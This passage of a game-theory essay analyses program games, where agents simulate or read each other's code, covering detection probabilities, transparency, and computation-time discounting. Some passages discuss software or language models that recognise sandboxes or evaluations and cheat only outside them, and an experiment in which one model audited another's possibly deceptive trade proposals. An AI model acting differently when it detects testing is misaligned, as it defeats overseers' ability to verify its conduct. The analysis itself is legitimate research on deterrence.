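Bob can choose from infinitely many robots, one for each set of probabilities, but he needs to consider only finitely many. In the partial-trust game, he needs to consider three, with cooperation rates of 88.2%, 71.4% and 0%. In general, these are the robots whose probabilities lie at the corners of the regions where Alice's best reply stays the same. Their number can grow exponentially with the number of actions.

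As with pure-strategy simulation, it is hard to tell in advance whether both players will benefit. It is NP-hard to decide whether mixed-strategy simulation adds an equilibrium that both players strictly prefer to every equilibrium of the base game. The problem is also NP-hard if we consider only one player's payoff or the sum of both payoffs.

The proof uses a game in which simulation always makes a good outcome possible. The players can choose between two identical trust games. Bob chooses at random between two robots, one that cooperates in the first game and one that cooperates in the second. Alice simulates every time to find out which one he has submitted, so she gets 1 − c and he gets 1. The hard part is determining whether they could have got 1 each without simulation.

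To make this difficult, Kovařík and colleagues add a third game built from a network with two groups of points. This game has an equilibrium worth 1 to each player exactly when the network contains k points in one group that are all linked to the same k points in the other. Finding such a pattern is known to be NP-hard.

### What a committed cut-off would change

All these results assume that Alice makes her best reply after simulating and that she breaks ties in Bob's favour. The tie-breaking assumption usually makes little difference. If she walked out on a robot that cooperated exactly 83.3% of the time, Bob could raise the rate to 83.4%, and she would then trust the robot. Her expected profit of $80 would still not cover the $2,000 fee.

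The trust games in the hardness proof are an exception. In those games, Alice gets 1 against a fully cooperative robot whether she trusts it or walks out, and walking out is better if the robot cooperates at any lower rate. If she broke this tie against Bob, he couldn't get her to trust him by cooperating more.

The assumption that she makes her best reply is much more important. Kovařík and colleagues left relaxing it to future work in their earlier paper and kept it in their later one. But the simple trust game shows what a commitment could achieve. Suppose Alice's program walks out on every simulated robot that cooperates less than 99% of the time, and Bob knows this before he submits his robot. Without the program, the threat would not be credible, because Alice earns 17.6 by trusting a robot that cooperates 98% of the time and nothing by walking out.

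Bob now has two sensible choices. A robot that cooperates with 99% probability earns him 20 × 0.99 + 100 × 0.01 = 20.8 whether or not Alice simulates. If his robot is going to fail her test anyway, he does best with one that always defects, which earns him 100 when she trusts it without simulating and nothing when she simulates.

Suppose first that Alice has committed to the cut-off but can still decide whether to simulate. Bob is indifferent when 100(1 − s) = 20.8, so she simulates 79.2% of the time. A simulation saves her 100 if he has submitted the defecting robot, so he submits it 2% of the time. Alice's payoff is 0.98 × 18.8 − 2, or about 16.4, compared with 0 when she had no cut-off. A cut-off of 100% would raise it to 17.6, the same as with pure-strategy simulation, so in this game a commitment to punish small amounts of defection fully makes up for being unable to predict the robot's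 coin flip.

If Alice can also commit to a simulation rate, Bob no longer submits the defecting robot. For a cut-off k, his best passing robot earns him 100 − 80k, so the defecting robot doesn't pay as long as

100(1 − s) ≤ 100 − 80k, which means s ≥ 0.8k.

The table shows the payoffs at this threshold for a fee of $2,000, assuming that Bob chooses the passing robot.

| Cut-off k | Simulation probability s | Alice | Bob |
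|---|---|---|---|
| 83.3% | 66.7% | −1.3 | 33.3 |
| 90% | 72% | 6.6 | 28 |
| 99% | 79.2% | 17.2 | 20.8 |
| 100% | 80% | 18.4 | 20 |

With a stricter cut-off, Alice has to simulate slightly more, because passing the test becomes less attractive to Bob. But she gains much more from the extra cooperation than she pays in extra fees, so with these numbers she should demand perfect cooperation.

Bob may not be able to meet a strict cut-off. Suppose a fault makes even his best robot defect 2% of the time. If he doesn't know about the fault and submits that robot, a program with a 99% cut-off rejects the robot whenever the program simulates, and Alice's average payoff falls to 2.1. If he does know, the result is even worse for Alice. His best robot will fail the test anyway, so he has a reason to submit one that always defects, and Alice would then lose about $22,400 on average.

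Alice can reduce this danger by committing to a graded response. Her program could simulate 80% of the time and walk out with a probability that depends on what it finds. That probability would be about 9% for a robot that cooperates 98% of the time, 36% for one that cooperates 90% of the time, and 100% for one that always defects. These probabilities cancel what Bob would gain from each amount of defection, so his average payoff is 20 whichever robot he submits. If the program simulates and walks out slightly more often, he does best to cooperate as often as he can. With the faulty 98% robot, Alice would still earn about $14,700 on average, because her program would rarely turn it away.

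## What if a simulation can miss a defection?

Even the strictest cut-off works only if the simulation reveals defections. Suppose that when Alice simulates a defecting assistant in the trust game with Bobble, she discovers the defection with detection probability d. Otherwise the assistant looks honest, and she trusts it. Honest assistants always look honest, and a simulation still costs $7,000.

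A defection now fails only if Alice's program simulates and the simulation works, which happens with probability sd. Bobble earns 150(1 − sd) on average by defecting and 25 by cooperating, so the program deters it as long as

sd ≥ 5/6.

If d is 0.9, the program has to simulate about 93% of the time, compared with 83% when simulation never fails. Alice's payoff falls slightly, from 19.2 to 18.5.

If d is below 5/6, the program can't deter Bobble by walking out, even if it simulates every time. For example, at d = 0.8, one defecting assistant in five looks honest, so Bobble earns an average of 150/5 = 30 by defecting, compared with 25 by being honest. Alice can't solve this by also turning away some of the assistants that look honest. However she mixes simulation and blind trust, a defecting assistant gets a deal at least 1 − d times as often as an honest one, and each of its deals is worth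 six times as much to Bobble.

If Alice can't commit to a simulation rate, Bobble has to defect often enough to make simulating worthwhile. A simulation saves her 100 only if Bobble has defected and the simulation reveals it, so she is indifferent when 100qd = c, or

q = c/(100d).

At d = 0.9, Bobble defects 7.8% of the time instead of 7%, and Alice's payoff falls from 16.25 to about 15.3. She would get the same payoff from a perfect simulation with a fee of c/d. This holds only when d is above 5/6. Below that, Alice always walks out in every equilibrium.

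### Harsher retaliation and repeated checks

Harsher retaliation can make up for poor detection. In general, sd must be at least g/(g + l), where g is Bobble's gain from an undetected defection and l is its loss from a detected one. The table shows how often a committed program has to simulate.

| Payoff of a detected defector | Required sd | d = 0.9 | d = 0.6 | d = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5/6 | 93% | impossible | impossible |
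| −100 | 1/2 | 56% | 83% | impossible |
| −1,100 | 1/10 | 11% | 17% | 33% |

With the harshest punishment, a simulation that misses 70% of defections is still good enough. It costs Alice only about $2,300 per play on average, but she has to commit to it. Without commitment, such a simulation is never worth more than 20d = $6,000 to her, so she wouldn't pay $7,000 for it even if a court handled the punishment.

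Alice could also simulate the assistant more than once. If each run misses a defection 30% of the time and the misses are independent, both runs miss it only 9% of the time. Walking out is then enough to deter Bobble, although Alice pays two fees and her payoff drops to about 12.2. If the misses have a common cause, such as a hidden piece of code, a second run will miss the same defections as the first.

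*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) derives a similar condition for a proposer who may lie to a validator. It combines the chance of an audit and the chance that the audit exposes the lie into a single probability, which corresponds to sd, and allows for any extra cost of writing the lie.

They also ran an experiment in which one copy of GPT-4.1 proposed trades and another approved or rejected them. Each proposal came with up to four claims that the second model could check, such as whether the trade stayed within a risk limit. Audits took place 30% of the time. The share of approved trades that broke the rules was 0.6% when audits checked one randomly chosen claim and 1.0% when they checked all four, a difference within the normal variation between runs.

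Bańka and Chudziak conclude that random spot checks deter lying, but one of their settings did not meet their own condition for deterrence. In that setting, a liar gained 2 if undetected and lost 1 if detected, so deterrence required detecting about two thirds of lies. Even perfect audits would have detected only 30%, so liars should have gained on average. Yet only 0.4% of approved trades broke the rules, so something other than the threat of detection must have kept that share low.

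### Where missed defections come from

One reason a simulation can miss a defection is that Alice sees only part of the code. The instruction to steal the money might be in the part of its assistant's code that Bobble didn't share. If Bobble chooses which part to share, it can hide the instruction in the rest, and d is zero for a deliberate defection. If Alice can pick a random quarter of the code after Bobble has submitted all of it, she has a one in four chance of finding an instruction that sits in one place. With the harshest punishment in the table, that chance is enough if she checks 40% of the time.

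The code Alice simulates might also differ from the code that acts. Kovařík and colleagues point out that the other party could supply fake source code, or change the code after sharing it. Program games rule this out by assuming that the program others read is also the one that plays. In the trust game, Alice would need a way to check that the assistant handling her money is the one she tested. Otherwise she could simulate the code she was given with perfect accuracy and still not learn that Bobble intends to cheat.

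Randomness can make a simulation miss a defection even when the code is complete and genuine. Suppose the assistant draws new random numbers each time it runs, and Alice can watch what it does but can't read its probabilities. She simulates it once in every play and walks out if it defects. An assistant that always defects never gets a deal, but one that cooperates 60% of the time passes the test 60% of the time and then earns Bobble 0.6 × 25 + 0.4 × 150 = 75 on average. Overall, Bobble gets 0.6 × 75 = 45, which is more than the 25 it would get if the assistant always cooperated.

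More runs solve this problem. If Alice runs the assistant n times and walks out after any defection, an assistant that cooperates with probability p each time earns Bobble pⁿ(150 − 125p) on average. With five or more runs, Bobble does best to set p to 1. To see why five is enough, suppose the assistant defects with a small probability ε. Defecting gains Bobble about 125ε on average in the real interaction. But the assistant also has a probability of about 5ε of defecting in one of the five runs and losing a deal worth 25, for an average loss of about 125ε. In general, the number of runs has to be at least g/l. If most of the $7,000 is spent on building the sandbox, the extra runs may cost very little.

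Extra runs don't help if the assistant can recognise the sandbox. A program could behave well whenever it recognises a simulation and defect otherwise. It would defeat constant simulation if it recognised more than one simulation in six. Duclaux and colleagues make the same point about black-box testing, where the tester sees only how a program responds to a set of test inputs. The owner can change the program's behaviour on every other input without the tester noticing. Testing therefore deters cheating only if the program can't tell real inputs from test inputs.

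### Can a simulation be indistinguishable from reality?

Kovarik and colleagues reply to two versions of this objection. The first is that indistinguishable simulations are impossible in principle, perhaps because an agent can tell that it is conscious and a simulated agent would not be. They don't think this argument applies to software, whether or not it works for people. A program receives its whole environment as a stream of bits, and whoever controls the computer can feed it the same bits in a simulation as in reality. Developers already test many simple programs that can't distinguish a test from actual use.

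The second version is that no simulation can be indistinguishable from reality in practice, for instance because a capable agent could pick an experiment at random and find a flaw. Kovarik and colleagues take this version more seriously, and suggest asking whether some agent is advanced enough to do a particular task but simple enough to put in a convincing simulation of that task.

In one example, Alice and Bob are each willing to give money to a charity if the other does too, but each worries that the other will take advantage. They authorise a third person, Cecile, to donate up to $100,000 on behalf of each of them. Each sends her a program that takes a list of the donations from earlier simulated runs and returns a donation between $0 and $100,000. Cecile simulates the programs and then runs them once more to decide the actual donations.

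Neither program can distinguish the real run from a simulated one, because each receives only a list of numbers and has no other contact with the world, unless a security flaw in Cecile's computer gives it more information. The simulated code is also genuine, since Cecile simulates the same programs that decide the donations.

Now suppose the programs themselves have to send the money from Alice's and Bob's online bank accounts. They could then look at everything in those accounts, and Cecile would have to build convincing copies of the banks' systems. Kovarik and colleagues think it plausible that the difficulty rises sharply the more an agent interacts with the world, and they leave the practical limits to future work.

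Bobble's assistant is closer to the second case because it manages a bank account. A language model would be particularly difficult to test with such a simulation. Researchers who tested leading models in 2025 found that they could tell evaluations from ordinary use much more often than chance, although not reliably. This doesn't give a value for d, since a model can recognise a test without behaving any differently in it. But an owner who wants the model to cheat can use this ability.

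Alice can make her sandbox more realistic, or she can make the real task look more like the sandbox, for example by letting the assistant act only through a narrow interface that she can copy exactly. The second approach makes Cecile's job easy.

### Paying for more accurate information

So far, Alice has not been able to change the detection probability. Economists have also studied games in which a player can pay more for better information.

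In *Games with espionage* (Solan and Yariv, 2004), one player can buy noisy information about the other's plans. In almost all games with two actions per player, the price determines whether the spy buys information but not how accurate that information is. The spy also acts on the information as if it were certain.

The trust game helps explain both results. Suppose Alice can choose the detection probability d and pays more for a higher value. She buys one report in every play, trusts Bobble if the report is clean and walks out otherwise. Bobble is indifferent between cooperating and defecting only if 150(1 − d) = 25, so in equilibrium Alice chooses d = 5/6. If accuracy becomes more expensive, Bobble has to defect more often to make it worth buying. Above some price, Alice stops buying reports and walks out.

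Young and Belmonte (2020), in *Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information*, replace the unreliable spy with what they call an oracle. A player pays the oracle an amount x, and with probability I(x) it reveals the other player's actual move. Otherwise it reveals nothing, so the player is never misled.

In one of their examples, players A and B each choose between two options, and A tries to match B's choice. A wins 1 from B if both choose the first option and 2 if both choose the second. Without an oracle, each player chooses the first option two thirds of the time, and A wins an average of 2/3. If A knew B's choice, A would win an average of 4/3, so the information is worth 2/3.

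When the price of information is high, A buys none. As the price falls, A buys more, while B keeps choosing the first option two thirds of the time. Once A is buying a 50% chance of an answer, further price drops don't increase that chance. A pays less for it, and B shifts towards the first option, where there is less to lose. In games with more actions, these two phases can alternate several times.

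The same thing happens in the trust game. Suppose the chance of an answer grows with the square root of the payment, so doubling the chance costs four times as much. The table shows, for four price levels, the equilibrium in which Alice buys information.

| Price of a 50% chance of an answer | Chance Alice buys | Amount she pays | Bobble's defection probability q | Alice's payoff | Bobble's payoff |
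|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 25% | $2,500 | 20% | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| $5,000 | 50% | $5,000 | 20% | 5 | 15 |
| $3,000 | 83% | $8,300 | 20% | 8.3 | 25 |
| $1,000 | 83% | $2,800 | 6.7% | 19.4 | 25 |

In the first three rows, Bobble defects 20% of the time, which leaves Alice indifferent between trusting and walking out when the oracle is silent. An answer is then worth $20,000 to her, so she keeps buying until another $1,000 would raise her chance of getting one by less than five percentage points. At a price of $5,000, she buys a 50% chance of an answer and trusts Bobble after one silence in five. Once the chance reaches 5/6, she always trusts Bobble after a silence. If she bought any more information, Bobble would strictly prefer to cooperate and the information would become worthless. Further price cuts therefore reduce Bobble's defection rate rather than raise the chance she buys.

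The original trust game had no such intermediate phase because each extra percentage point of simulation probability cost Alice the same amount. Simulating with probability s cost her sc, so she either never simulated or did so with probability 5/6.

Simulations that sometimes crash weaken deterrence much less than simulations that sometimes make a defector look honest. Suppose half of Alice's simulations fail. If the failures make defectors look honest, walking out cannot deter Bobble, however often she simulates. If the simulations crash instead, Alice knows that she has learned nothing from them, and she can commit to simulating every time and trusting Bobble after only one in five crashes. An honest Bobble then gets a deal 60% of the time, which is worth 15 to it on average. A defecting Bobble gets a deal only 10% of the time, but this is also worth 15 on average. If Alice trusts Bobble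 slightly less often after a crash, Bobble does strictly better by cooperating. Alice then keeps about 15 − 7 = 8, whereas she would get nothing if the failures made defectors look honest.

The simulated player may be able to influence the noise. *Strategically Acting on Information* (2024) describes an earlier model by Barrachina and others in which a monopolist can expand its capacity to keep out a competitor. The competitor receives a noisy signal of whether the monopolist has expanded, and the monopolist can distort that signal.

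In the trust game, Bobble would gain nothing by openly making its assistant harder to test. If d stays above 5/6, Bobble still earns 25 in equilibrium, and if d falls below that, Alice walks out and Bobble earns nothing. Bobble has more reason to interfere secretly, because Alice would keep simulating at the old rate while more defections went undetected. So Alice needs to know how good her simulations are, and she could find out by testing them on assistants she has programmed to steal.

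### Information that costs nothing

In other models, players don't choose how much to find out. Halpern and Pass (2018) study "translucent" players. As Kovařík and colleagues describe them, each player tentatively settles on a strategy and can then deviate from it, but the other player may notice. In effect, each player simulates the other for free, but unreliably.

Take Bill and Rose's Prisoner's Dilemma, in which mutual cooperation pays each player 3. Suppose both players intend to cooperate, but each will defect if they notice that the other is about to. A player who deviates gets 4 if the other doesn't notice and 1 otherwise. If the chance of being noticed is v, deviating doesn't pay as long as

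4(1 − v) + v ≤ 3, which means v ≥ 1/3.

This is much lower than the 5/6 needed in the trust game because the temptation is smaller. A successful defection gains 1 and a detected one loses 2, whereas Bobble stood to gain 125 or lose 25. Neither player gives up any payoff to get the information either, so neither is tempted to stop looking once the other behaves well.

A program may also cooperate without predicting what its opponent will do. In a model by Oesterheld and others (2023), as Duclaux and colleagues describe it, each program receives only a number measuring how similar the two programs are, and chooses the probability of each action based on it. Two players could submit programs that cooperate when the number is high enough. A player who switched to a program that always defects would usually lower the number and lose the other player's cooperation.

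Noise in the number can make a program miss a defector or mistake a matching program for a stranger. Suppose each of two matching programs independently mistakes the other for a stranger with probability α, and defects when it does. These false alarms make the other player's cooperation depend less on one's own behaviour, so the minimum chance of detecting a defector rises from 1/3 to (1 + 2α)/3, which is 40% when α is 10%.

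Players may also be able to choose what they disclose. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) studies players who can commit to revealing private information if the others make suitable commitments in return. For instance, Bobble might be willing to show Alice all of its code, including its trade secrets, but only if Alice commits to not copying them. If such an agreement is possible, legitimate secrecy need not keep the detection probability low permanently.

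### Beliefs instead of source code

Duclaux and colleagues offer a more general model of what programs can learn about each other. All players choose from the same finite library of programs. Each program receives a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's code. The belief is a list of probabilities, one for each program in the library, such as a 70% probability that the opponent is program A and a 30% probability that it is program B.

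A rule called a transparency map determines which belief each program produces. Under full transparency, the belief assigns 100% probability to the program the opponent submitted, as in an ordinary program game. With no transparency, the belief is the same whatever the opponent submitted, so choosing a program amounts to choosing an action in the base game. Intermediate cases are possible, such as a belief that reveals only which company wrote the program.

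Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has undetectable deviations if they can always replace their program with one that produces the same belief but takes any action they like. The main theoretical result is that if both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of pure-strategy program equilibria are exactly the pure-strategy equilibria of the base game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

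A program can respond only to the belief it receives. If a player can switch from cooperation to defection without changing that belief, the opponent's program will do the same as before, so the player gains by switching. This is true however much else the belief reveals. Suppose it identifies the code's author, programming language and length, but for each combination of these the library contains both a program that always cooperates and one that always defects. Then players can't use the information to support cooperation.

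This is an extreme version of the problem with Bobble's code. Alice needs information that would be different if Bobble defected, and a large amount of other information is no substitute. In the trust game, a transparency map always gives the same belief for the same program, so the opponent's program detects a particular change either every time or never. Here, a simulation might detect the change with probability 0.3, which can be enough to deter defection if the punishment is harsh.

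As in ordinary program games, every pure-strategy equilibrium of the base game, such as mutual defection, remains an equilibrium whatever the transparency map.

A program also needs a rule for acting on an uncertain belief. Duclaux and colleagues give each program a caution level between 0 and 1. The program works out what it would do against each possible opponent and adds up the probabilities of those it would cooperate with. If the total is at least the caution level, it cooperates. With a caution level of 0.8 and the belief above, a program that would cooperate with A but not with B would defect, because the total is only 70%. With a caution level of 0.6, it would cooperate, and would be exploited if the opponent was B and defected.

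### More transparency, more cooperation

Duclaux and colleagues tested this model on a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays each player 2 and mutual defection pays 0. If only one player defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1. Their library contained eight programs. One always cooperates and one always defects. Four run their opponent against simple test programs; for example, one copies whatever the opponent does against a program that always cooperates. The last two are the proof-searching programs that Critch and colleagues study, one that defects unless it can prove cooperation and one that cooperates unless it can prove defection.

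The beliefs came from two measures of how much two programs differ. The behavioural measure counts the opponents against which they act differently. The syntactic measure counts the edits needed to turn the structure of one program's code into that of the other. Under both measures, programs closer to the real one get more probability, and a single setting controls how much more.

To compare the two, the researchers defined transparency as the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes on average. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes three yes-or-no questions, so a transparency of 0.48 corresponds to answering about 1.4 of them.

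The researchers varied transparency from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and calculated all the equilibria at each step for several caution levels. They also simulated populations that started with random mixtures of the eight programs. In these simulations, a program became more common whenever it earned more than the average. The table shows the lowest transparency at which an equilibrium with full cooperation existed.

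| Caution level | Behavioural measure | Syntactic measure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

More cautious programs need more transparency for full cooperation to be an equilibrium, and programs that require certainty need full transparency. At each of these caution levels, full cooperation remained an equilibrium at every level of transparency above the minimum needed.

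The populations changed just as abruptly. With a caution level of 0.8 and the behavioural measure, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 led to mutual defection. At 0.48, every simulated population reached full cooperation, even though mutual defection was still an equilibrium. Below the threshold, populations ended in mutual defection except in three narrow ranges under the behavioural measure, where they cycled between programs and both players cooperated about 20% of the time.

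Under full transparency, the program that defects unless it can prove its opponent will cooperate was the only one that appeared in every fully cooperative equilibrium, always with a probability of at least 1/9. It cooperates with copies of itself, and no other program in the library could exploit it. Defectors could, however, invade populations of unconditional cooperators.

The experiments provide good evidence that partial information can be enough for cooperation, but the exact thresholds mean little outside this library. They are sharp partly because the programs are designed to switch from defection to cooperation all at once when the total probability reaches their caution level. The two measures also give different thresholds at the same level of transparency, so the threshold depends on what a signal reveals as well as how much. Duclaux and colleagues leave open whether more transparency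 generally supports more cooperation. More transparency lets programs detect more deviations, but it also changes the beliefs they act on, which could upset an existing equilibrium.

The single threshold at each caution level also depends on an unsolved problem in logic. Two of the other programs begin by simulating their opponent against a program that always defects. When the defect-unless-proof program meets either of them, its action depends on whether it can find a short enough proof that its own search for a proof fails against the program that always defects. Nobody knows whether such short proofs exist, and the table assumes they don't. If they do, full cooperation is still an equilibrium at high transparency, but for the more cautious programs it is also an equilibrium in some ranges of low transparency, with gaps in between where it is impossible.

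## What if computing time is deducted from the payoff?

Fortnow's model reduces a player's payoff slightly with every step its program takes, just as economists value a dollar next year at less than a dollar today. A flat fee of $7,000 is a cruder way to charge for simulation, because it is the same for a program that finishes in a second as for one that takes a week, even though the first costs less to run.

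He had suggested the idea in a blog post, *Discounted Time* (2008). Computer scientists usually set a hard time limit, so a program that needs an hour may succeed while one that needs 61 minutes fails. With discounted computation time, the extra minute makes only a small difference.

### A price on every step

Each player submits a program in any ordinary programming language, and each program receives the code of both programs. If a player's program takes t steps, its payoff is δᵗ times what it would get in the base game, where δ is slightly below 1. Fortnow suggests a δ of about 1 − 10⁻¹². A million steps then reduce the payoff by about a millionth. The payoff halves after about 6.9 × 10¹¹ steps, which take about 12 minutes at a billion steps per second.

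A player whose program never halts gets 0. If the other player's program does halt, that player gets the highest payoff the program's action could have earned, discounted for the program's own computing time.

Each player's payoff is reduced only for the steps their own program takes, because Fortnow did not want to punish one player for the other's slow program. But a program that simulates its opponent has to carry out the opponent's steps itself, so those steps reduce its owner's payoff too.

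### The agreed program

Fortnow proves a folk theorem for this model. Roughly, if the players could coordinate their actions so that both get more than they would under punishment, some equilibrium comes as close as they like to those payoffs, provided δ is close enough to 1. In that equilibrium, both players submit a version of this program:

```
program A, containing a random string rA:
    if program B is not the agreed program:
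        move = run(program B, playing against A)
        return the action that hurts B most, given move
    rB = the random string in program B
    combined = rA XOR rB
    return A's part of the joint action listed for combined
```

For example, the two friends each get 2 at their own favourite event and 1 at the other's, so they could both average 1.5 by always going together and choosing each event half the time.

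Before submitting their programs, Alice and Bob each toss a coin and write the result into their code as a 0 or a 1. Each program checks that the other is the agreed text, apart from this digit, and then compares the digits. If they match, both programs go to Alice's favourite, and if they differ, both go to Bob's. With longer strings, the programs use XOR to compare them digit by digit, which lets the players choose among more joint actions and set their probabilities more finely.

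If Bob's coin is fair, the digits match half the time whatever Alice writes, so she can't improve her odds by choosing her digit. The coins can therefore appear openly in the code, unlike the coin that decided whether Alice would simulate Bobble's assistant. But the players have to submit their programs without seeing each other's. If Alice saw Bob's first, she could copy his digit and get her favourite outcome every time.

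Suppose Bob instead submits a program that always goes to his favourite event. Alice's program detects that the text is different, runs Bob's program to find out where he is going, and goes to the other event, so Bob gets 0. If his program never halts, both players get 0 because Alice's program waits for it forever.

In equilibrium the texts match, so neither program runs the other, and the only computing time deducted from the players' payoffs is the time spent comparing the texts. A program simulates its opponent only after a deviation. In the trust game, by contrast, Alice had to simulate honest assistants five times in six, at an average cost of $5,833, because simulation was her only way to detect a defection. Here the comparison detects the deviation, and simulation only helps the program choose the punishment. In the Prisoner's Dilemma even that is unnecessary, because defecting is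 the harshest punishment whatever the deviator does.

### Why nobody skips the check

Even comparing programs takes time, so each player might be tempted to leave out the comparison. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a comparison that takes three million steps reduces the payoff from mutual cooperation by about 0.00001. Bob could avoid this deduction by submitting a program that cooperates immediately, but Alice's program would detect the omission in his code and defect, leaving him with 0 instead of almost 3.

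If he is going to fail the check anyway, he does best to defect immediately, which earns him 1. The agreed program is better as long as 3δᵗ is greater than 1, so the check can take up to

t = ln 3 / 10⁻¹² ≈ 1.1 × 10¹² steps,

or about 18 minutes at a billion steps per second.

Discounting alone would not stop players from skipping a simulation that nobody can see. Suppose that in the trust game, simulating the assistant takes long enough to cost Alice 28% of whatever she earns, which is $7,000 when Bobble is honest. She can't commit to simulating, and Bobble defects with probability q. In thousands of dollars, she earns an average of 18(1 − q) by simulating and 25(1 − q) − 100q by trusting blindly. These are equal when q = 7/107, so Bobble defects about 6.5% of the time, compared with 7% under the flat fee. The rate is slightly lower because when a simulation reveals a defection, Alice walks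 out with 0 and there is nothing to deduct. Otherwise the equilibrium is much the same as before, and she still simulates five times in six.

### How far the punishment can go

A program that sees the deviator's move before choosing its own can punish more severely than one that can't. Suppose Alice and Bob each show one side of a coin. Alice gets 1 if the sides match, and Bob gets 1 if they don't.

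If Bob wants to hold Alice's payoff down but has to settle on heads or tails in advance, she matches him and gets 1. This is her pure minimax payoff, the lowest he can hold her to with a single fixed action when she responds as well as possible:

min over Bob's actions of (max over Alice's actions of Alice's payoff).

If he can choose at random, he can hold her to 1/2. If his program runs hers first, he can always show the other side, and she gets 0. In Fortnow's construction, a deviator therefore gets at most

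max over its own actions of (min over the opponent's actions of the deviator's payoff),

which is never higher than the pure minimax and is sometimes much lower. (Fortnow describes the punishment as the pure minimax, but the printed formulas mix up the two players' payoffs.)

This severity makes lopsided agreements possible. Without readable code, Alice and Bob would each get 1/2 in the coin game. With Fortnow's programs, they could agree on a plan that gives Alice 0.7 and Bob 0.3, and Bob would keep to it because deviating earns him 0. This works only because programs in the model are deterministic. If Bob's program could toss a coin that Alice's simulation couldn't predict, deviating would earn him 1/2, so he would no longer keep to the agreement.

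### When there is nothing to pay with

If the agreement gives a player v and the punishment leaves it with m, the check can take up to ln(v/m)/10⁻¹² steps. For v = 1.01 and m = 1, that is about ten seconds of computing. If v equals m, the check can't take even one extra step.

Fortnow gives an example in which this rules out an agreement completely. Alice's payoff comes first.

| | Bob: left | Bob: right |
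|---|---|---|
| **Alice: up** | 1, 5 | 1, 4 |
| **Alice: down** | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

Suppose Alice and her opponent want payoffs of 1 and 3, respectively. They could get these by playing up and left half the time and down and right the other half. Alice can guarantee herself 1 by playing up, and no outcome gives her more. The agreed program takes time to compare the codes, which would leave her with slightly less than 1, so she prefers a program that plays up immediately.

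Alice could try to avoid the delay by choosing at random between two instant programs, one that plays up and one that plays down. Bob would then always play left, because it gives him 5 instead of 4 against up and makes no difference against down. But Alice earns 0 from down when Bob plays left, so she would stop playing down. No equilibrium comes close to the payoffs they wanted. The folk theorem therefore requires a game in which players can do better than under punishment, and its proof requires that both can do so at the same time.

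### Why losses cause trouble

Multiplying payoffs by δᵗ shrinks losses as well as gains. Fortnow and Santhanam (2009), in *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time*, point out that a player facing a loss would therefore want to procrastinate. In Chicken, a driver who swerves gets −1, but a program that never finishes deciding would get 0. Both papers avoid this problem by allowing only payoffs of zero or more.

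Deducting computing time also limits punishment. With a fine that left Bobble at −1,100, Alice needed to simulate only one time in ten to deter it from defecting. In Fortnow's model, Bobble could escape the fine with a program that never halts, so the worst payoff for a detected defector is 0. Bobble gets 25 by being honest, so it loses at most 25 if detected, and Alice would still need to simulate five times in six to deter it.

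Adding a constant to all payoffs, which normally makes no difference in game theory, doesn't solve the problem. If we add 100 to every payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 103 and mutual defection 101. The longest worthwhile check falls from 1.1 × 10¹² steps to about 2 × 10¹⁰, because each step takes away a share of a much larger payoff. The model makes sense only if a payoff of 0 is as bad as waiting forever.

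### Two copies that differ by a space

Fortnow's construction depends on exact matching, apart from the random strings, and a mismatch is even more costly than with Tennenholtz's programs.

Suppose Alice and Bob both submit the agreed program, but Bob's copy contains an extra space. Each program finds that the other is not the agreed text and starts to run it. The simulated program does the same, and so on, so neither program halts and both players get 0. Two of Tennenholtz's programs would have defected against each other and earned 1 each.

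Proof-based programs tolerate such differences, as Duclaux and colleagues note, but searching for a proof takes time. Five characters of ordinary text take up 40 bits, and there are about 1.1 × 10¹² strings shorter than that. A program that tried them all, at one step each, would use up the entire gain from cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma before it reached a proof of any useful length, so it would need a much faster way to find one.

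### Naming the largest number

Fortnow also applies the construction to a game with infinitely many actions. Two players each name an integer, and whoever names the larger one gets $100. If the numbers are equal, each player gets $50. The game has no Nash equilibrium, because whatever strategy one player uses, even a random one, the other can name a number large enough to win almost every time.

With readable code, both players can submit a program that names 1 if the other program is the agreed one. Otherwise, it runs the other program and names the result plus 1. If both submit this program, each gets almost $50, while a player who deviates gets nothing. The threat requires simulation because a deviator could beat any fixed number.

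The simulation can have a time limit. Suppose Alice's program stops simulating after T steps and names some default number. Bob could submit a program that idles for slightly longer than T steps and then names a larger one. He would win $100, but the delay would reduce its value to 100δᵀ, which is less than $50 if T is about 7 × 10¹¹ steps, or 12 minutes of computing. A simulation that stops then still deters him, because outlasting it costs him more than he gains. The limit would also stop two mismatched copies from simulating each other forever.

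Fortnow and Santhanam study the same game when computing time is deducted from the payoff but players can't read each other's code. They look for uniform equilibria, in which neither player can gain in the limit by switching strategies as the cost of each step falls towards zero. In every such equilibrium, both players' payoffs go to 0, because each spends so long writing out an enormous number that winning is no longer worth anything. If they could read each other's code, they could keep almost the whole $100.

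The model also allows each player to have its own discount rate. If both are equally impatient but one has a computer that is a million times faster, each step reduces that player's payoff by about a millionth as much as it reduces the other's. When one player's advantage is large enough, in some equilibria that player wins the largest-number game and still has a positive payoff after discounting.

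### Threatening to compute

In another of their examples, the factoring game, Alice sends Bob a whole number and he tries to find its prime factors. The winner gets 2 and the loser gets 1. Ordinary game theory predicts that Bob always wins, since anyone can factor a number given enough time.

If computing time is deducted from the payoff, the result depends on how hard factoring is. If a fast method can factor almost all the numbers that Alice could quickly generate, Bob wins in every uniform equilibrium. If factoring is hard on average, there is also an equilibrium in which Alice sends a long random number and Bob gives up immediately. His payoff from giving up is 1, so with δ = 1 − 10⁻¹², trying to win is worthwhile only if he can find the factors in fewer than about 6.9 × 10¹¹ steps. These results hold even if Bob's computer is much faster than Alice's, as long as the advantage is polynomial.

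Fortnow makes a similar point about chess, with payoffs of 100 for a win, 50 for a draw and 1 for a loss. Even a certain win isn't worth more than 4.6 × 10¹² steps, since beyond that the player would have done better to resign at once. Searching the whole game would take far longer, so the player should look only a few moves ahead.

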